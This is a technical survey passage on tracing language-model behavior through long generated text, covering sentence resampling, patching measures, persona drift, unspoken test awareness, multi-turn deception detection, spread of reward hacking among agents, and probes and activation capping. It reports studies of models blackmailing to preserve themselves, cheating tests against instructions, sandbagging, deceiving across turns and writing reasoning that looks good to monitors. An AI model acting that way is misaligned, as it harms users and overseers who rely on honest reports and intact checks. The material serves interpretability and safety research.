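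*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) traces how models in a group change each other's minds. It gives a model a request, such as writing hate mail for a public figure, with the options "comply" and "refuse", and reads the model's decision right after the words "My updated answer is (". This makes the decision easy to measure, but a model that picks "refuse" from a list might still write the letter when asked directly.

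The other behaviors below each break at least one premise:

| Behavior | What fails |
|---|---|
| Refusal decided by the first word of the reply | Nothing |
| Reaching an answer through written reasoning | Route: early sentences change what the model writes next |
| Persona drift | Output and route: the drift spans whole turns, and the user's replies may carry part of it |
| Awareness of being tested | Output: the awareness may never appear in the text |
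| Deception over several turns | Output: a statement may be deceptive only in light of another one |
| Copying a teammate's cheat | Output and causes: the cheat is a whole program, and several cues encourage it |
| Reacting to a trigger far back in the text | Route, if later text keeps the behavior going |

### Influence through generated text

When a model generates text, it samples each token from its predicted probabilities and takes that token as input at the next position. An early position can therefore influence a later one directly, through attention to the early activations, or indirectly, by changing which tokens the model generates in between.

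Gradients pass between positions only through attention, not through the sampled tokens. Whatever a token's probability was, the next input depends only on whether the model sampled it. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the sampled token the same, so the derivative is zero. Where the token changes, the input jumps to a different embedding and the derivative is undefined. A gradient computed on a finished transcript therefore holds every token in it fixed.

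Suppose a model writes "Wait" at some point with probability 0.3, and reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time when it does and 20 percent of the time otherwise. Its overall success rate is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. A component that raises the probability of "Wait" to 0.4 raises the success rate to 0.48. A gradient from the final answer misses this effect, whichever word the transcript contains.

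To measure the effect of a change, an experimenter has to rerun the model many times from the point of the change. With 100 continuations per setting, the standard error of the 7-point difference is itself about 7 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,200 continuations per setting. Reinforcement learning algorithms can estimate the gradient of an average outcome, but they also need many sampled continuations.

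*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches a model by replacing one hidden state, then lets the model generate text freely, so the patch can also act through the new text. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch effect is $(0.90 - 0.05)/0.05 = 17$. The effects were large whichever type of token supplied the patch. The paper attributes this to the sensitivity of the position that received the patch, so a large effect is weak evidence that the source token was special.

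### Sentences as the unit

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) resampled written reasoning one sentence at a time. The study used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time. The 20 reasoning traces, one correct and one incorrect per problem, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

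$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the answer with a replacement. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ discards replacements that mean nearly the same thing as the original. The continuations that keep one sentence are reused as the comparison for the next, so a trace of average length requires about 14,400 continuations.

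Sentences that make a plan or express doubt were more important than those that carry out calculations. An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranks the calculations highest. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning initially leads toward 20, and its expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal, and far more continuations reach the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer at that point misses the improvement because the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

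Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's internals in two ways while holding the text fixed. First, they found "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to focus on the same sentences (an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads). Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed.

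Blocking attention and resampling gave results with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention excludes. Still, the two methods will often identify different links as the most important. Removing the receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but the researchers didn't trace any sentence's influence to particular weights. Their analysis also doesn't fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the same conclusion.

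### Ideas that return and hints that accumulate

After a sentence is deleted, a model may express the same idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea did not return. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

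One study tested four reasoning models on an invented scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. For each model, it used 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appeared in some traces, took only about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the decision (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

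Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations are rationalizations, but the experiment shows only that writing them down makes little difference. It would not detect a motive that acts on the model's activations without appearing in the text.

They also found that replacement sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces usually had effects close to zero. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced on resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and compared 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. Its title states the conclusion, but if Macar and colleagues are right, experiments with inserted text may understate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

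Even a whole sentence can be too small a unit for attribution. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked 40 on which the hint worked. For each, they took a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more of the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. One sign of the bias was that "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

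In a similar experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate. The prompts differed only in the candidate's name and email address, about 10 tokens out of 1,250, so the original cause of any difference in the decisions was known exactly. But that cause acted through the model's reasoning. The researchers grouped sentences with similar meanings and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each group. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, strongly lowered it. The name affected which kinds of sentence the model wrote, which helps explain the bias even though the reasoning virtually never mentions ethnicity or gender.

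### A cheaper method that holds the text fixed

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid resampling. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit of the prompt or the reasoning at a time, usually a sentence or a step, and measures how probable each later unit remains. It then fits a linear model:

$$\log P(y_t) \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{r<t} \beta_{r,t}\, I(y_r) + \gamma_t$$

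The indicator $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. Here $x_s$ is a unit of the prompt and $y_r$ is an earlier unit of the response. In practice the method averages the log probability over the tokens of $y_t$, so long sentences don't dominate. A text with 150 units takes about 150 forward passes.

In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behavior better than those from the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors*. On one set of school mathematics problems, the advantage was as much as 15 to 30 percent, depending on the model. But the tests also kept the existing text fixed, so they don't measure how well the scores predict what a model would write instead.

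Deleting a sentence while keeping the later text fixed can understate its effect when the sentence works mainly by leading to the next one. Suppose sentence 12 causes the model to write sentence 13, which contains everything needed for the answer. Deleting sentence 12 but keeping sentence 13 barely changes the answer's probability, so the link from sentence 12 to the answer gets a low score. Resampling from sentence 12 would show its full effect. Wei and colleagues present their method as an explanation of one trace, not of the model's internal mechanisms.

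Both approaches need the raw reasoning traces, but some products show users only summaries. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared raw traces with summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 in an experiment involving a bet and a donation. Clear signs that the model suspected it was being tested appeared in 5.1 percent of the raw traces but only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

### Next-token and joint-token patching

Resampling text shows which sentences matter, but to find the components behind a long output, researchers need a patching measure that covers more than one token. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) describes two such measures and notes that almost all earlier work on circuits dealt with tasks whose output is a single token.

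Next-token patching compares the original and patched models at each position of a reference answer $y^*$ and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y_i \mid x, y^*_{<i}) \,\|\, P'(y_i \mid x, y^*_{<i})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $P$ is the original model's distribution, and $P'$ is the patched model's. At each position, both models receive the reference answer up to that point, so this measure needs only one forward pass per model and works with gradient-based methods.

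Joint-token patching compares the distributions over whole responses. By the chain rule of probability, this equals

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<i} \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P'(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The only difference is that the earlier tokens now come from the original model's own output. Long responses have too many possible beginnings to average over exactly, so researchers have to sample them.

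Suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" 90 percent of the time and "No" 10 percent of the time. A component has no effect after "Yes". After "No", patching it changes the probabilities of two possible next words from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.51. If the reference answer starts with "Yes", next-token patching gives the component a score of 0. Joint-token patching gives it $0.1 \times 0.51 = 0.051$. A component that matters only in rare replies can therefore score 0 on the first measure and low on the second, although rare replies may be the ones that concern safety researchers most.

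Joint-token patching also doesn't show what the patched model would write. If half of its replies become dishonest in a way the original model's never were, the divergence is at least 0.69, but a change of style alone could produce the same value. Telling the two apart requires sampling replies from the patched model and judging their content.

Sun used next-token patching to study addition in Gemma-2 2B, with sums of up to nine digits. For open-ended text with no right answer, Sun instead proposes patching in activations from a run where padding tokens replace the response. This identifies what the model needs to reproduce its response, compared with having written nothing.

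When Sun and colleagues copied weights between models, they measured an internal direction instead of output tokens. They did so because they think token-level measures are often too narrow to show whether a model has formed and maintained the internal state behind following an instruction. The difficulty with their approach is choosing the right direction.

### A persona that drifts

The character a chatbot presents can drift gradually over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged its activations over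 the tokens of its responses. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the model's default character.

Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their default character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The score for each turn is an average over its tokens, so no single logit measures the drift.

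The drift may depend less on distant turns than its gradual pace suggests. A regression that used only the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis. The same messages explained only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous response. But the user writes the latest message in reaction to the conversation, so earlier responses may have influenced the model through it. No gradient inside the model can trace influence that passes through the user. Putting the same message after different conversations would help separate its effect from that of the history.

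Lu and colleagues found that some kinds of message precede drift, such as emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself. They did not trace the drift to particular words, attention heads or weights.

Der and colleagues examined the model's internals more closely in one 14-turn conversation, in which it moved from refusing to complying and finally to repetitive nonsense. Their turn-level attribution graph started with 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and they then selected a smaller graph by hand. This smaller graph connects the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety.

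When they tried the same with token-level features, they found no feature for such attempts, and the strongest connections led to features for chemical names and JSON. Here the coarser unit gave a clearer explanation. But the researchers selected the chain by hand from a single conversation, and its clarity is not evidence that it is right. Their intervention tests used other conversations and support individual edges, not this particular chain.

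### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentions a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The probe is the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token, and a new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto that difference.

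In every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real user conversations at some layer, with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Token position mattered in one model, Nemotron3-49B. At the last token, the probe worked only in the first few layers, but when averaged over all tokens, it also worked in the middle layers. A researcher who read only the last token would have concluded that the later layers had lost the information.

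The models rarely mentioned being tested. On 1,000 prompts with three responses each, a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. The probe also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions. But when Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, three of them talked more about being tested. The judge's average scores for those three rose by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the fourth model responded irregularly.

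They therefore attributed the distinction to a direction in the activations of whole prompts. They did not identify which words revealed that a prompt was a test, or show that those words changed the models' behavior. Benchmark questions and user conversations also differ in subject, style and length, and the probe may respond partly to those differences.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, an optional feature of Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in tests, with a difference of 7.0 percent in the main model and 65.3 percent in a smaller one. Sentence-level attribution would miss this influence because there is no sentence about the test to remove.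 Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also report unspoken awareness of being tested that still responds to steering, and they tried several ways to find where in the text it arises.

The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests one reason for the silence. Anthropic accidentally trained two of its models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, on signals that depended on their written reasoning. This may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

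Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* uses output logits to estimate how likely a model is to write a sentence about being tested, even if it doesn't write one. This is a middle option between probing the model and waiting for it to mention the test. It gives per-token methods an output to measure, but only for awareness that the model has some tendency to express.

### Deception over several turns

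Suppose an agent reports in turn 3 that it ran every test, then mentions in turn 9 that two never started. Neither statement looks suspicious alone. *LH-Deception* (2025) therefore has an auditor model judge each turn against the entire history. The auditor records whether the turn involves falsification, concealment or equivocation, rates its severity from 0 to 4 and lists the evidence. These judgments are about the text, so they don't show what inside the model produced the contradiction.

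*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) attributes safety failures in conversations to turns and to tokens within them. Its scores come from a separate text encoder, ModernBERT, with added layers that combine up to 64 turns, so they show what helps that network recognize the failure, which may not be what caused it. The method also excludes the assistant's messages from its results, so in the example above it could identify something the user wrote but not the false report in turn 3.

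*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence through a model's earlier messages by attributing a response to earlier events in the conversation, then attributing each of those events to still earlier ones. If a wrong figure passes from a document into a summary and then into the final answer, attributing the answer once may lead only to the summary, but repeating the step leads back to the document.

On the paper's benchmark, this roughly doubled the F1 score for finding the right connections, a measure that penalizes both missed connections and false ones. The method works with whole turns because smaller units would make the graph harder to read and its scores harder to compare. It can use different attribution methods for each step, so its accuracy depends on theirs. An early mistake can also misdirect the rest of the search.

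### Cheating after seeing a cheat

Experiments on behavior alone provide some of the clearest evidence that context can change what a model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. Agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

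Those agents saw whatever their teammates happened to submit, but experiments with planted records confirmed the effect. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A model's weights were the same whether or not the record contained a cheat, so an account of its weights must also explain how the record changes what they do. Vaid's experiments separate some of the causes by editing the record. The table shows how many of 84 agents cheated under each version, with the last row from a separate experiment:

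| What agents saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat, "accepted" label and a sentence explaining acceptance | 81 |
| Cheat and sentence, no labels | 74 |
| Cheat and labels, no sentence | 68 |
| Cheat only | 54 |

Removing the labels prevented 7 cheats and removing the sentence prevented 13. If these effects added up, 61 agents would still have cheated with both removed. The actual number was 54, and the gap could be chance, so the causes look roughly separable when whole cues are removed. But most agents still cheated when they saw only the code, which both demonstrates a method and suggests that teammates tolerate it. Deleting tokens from the code would damage both the demonstration and the social signal.

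Vaid also used a probe on one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is the score when working alone and 1 is the score after explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap, and the evidence for a difference is weak. The probe reads only one layer, and its results don't show that this signal affects whether the model cheats.

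The effect still has no weight-level explanation. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights are not public. Researchers could start with an open-weight model that shows the same effect and with records that differ only in the label. They would then have to patch activations at the label and have the model write many complete programs after each patch, because different agents write different code to cheat.

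One of Vaid's experiments also tests whether events earlier in a conversation affect later cheating. After the first problem, agents got a new one with an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

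The notes therefore caused little of the effect, and something else in the conversation caused the rest. It could be the old record, but many of these agents had also cheated on the first problem, so their own code and reasoning were in the context too. A hidden trigger trained into a model poses the same problem. Patching may still find a short trigger that is far back in the context, although a long context may dilute the trigger's effect or contain copies of it. But once the model has begun to misbehave, its own text can sustain the behavior, and removing the trigger's activations then may change nothing.

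### Probes, steering and coarser units

Many safety purposes may not require tracing a behavior to particular tokens and weights, because a monitor only has to detect a dangerous state and a safeguard only has to prevent it.

The strongest support for this reply is a method from Lu and colleagues called activation capping. It keeps a model's activations from falling below a chosen value $\tau$ on the Assistant Axis:

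$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is a unit vector along the axis. If the projection $v^\top h$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 5, the method adds 3 units along the axis; it leaves projections above 5 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied the method at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that asked the models to play harmful roles, the method cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

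Probes have also been useful for auditing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and found that they also worked on new test and deployment prompts. It used related features to help uncover sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on a test of hazardous knowledge.

But detecting a state is different from detecting the harm it may lead to. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues put a model in a role and then asked it a harmful question. The model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at only 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, so a monitor that used only this axis would treat them alike, even though the demon gave harmful answers more often.

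The same gap appears with test awareness. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports that the direction for "I'm being evaluated" in Llama-3.1-8B accompanies sandbagging but doesn't drive it. Steering can also affect only some behaviors. According to the summary page *Evaluation Awareness*, when Anthropic suppressed directions for test awareness and related concepts in its Mythos Preview model, the model cooperated more with human misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

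The reply is therefore strongest when researchers already know which state to look for and can check that controlling it changes the behavior. It is weaker for behaviors that nobody has yet labeled, because a probe needs labeled examples. It also doesn't help researchers choose which weights to edit, because capping overrides the activations at every token while the model runs and leaves the weights that produced the drift unchanged.
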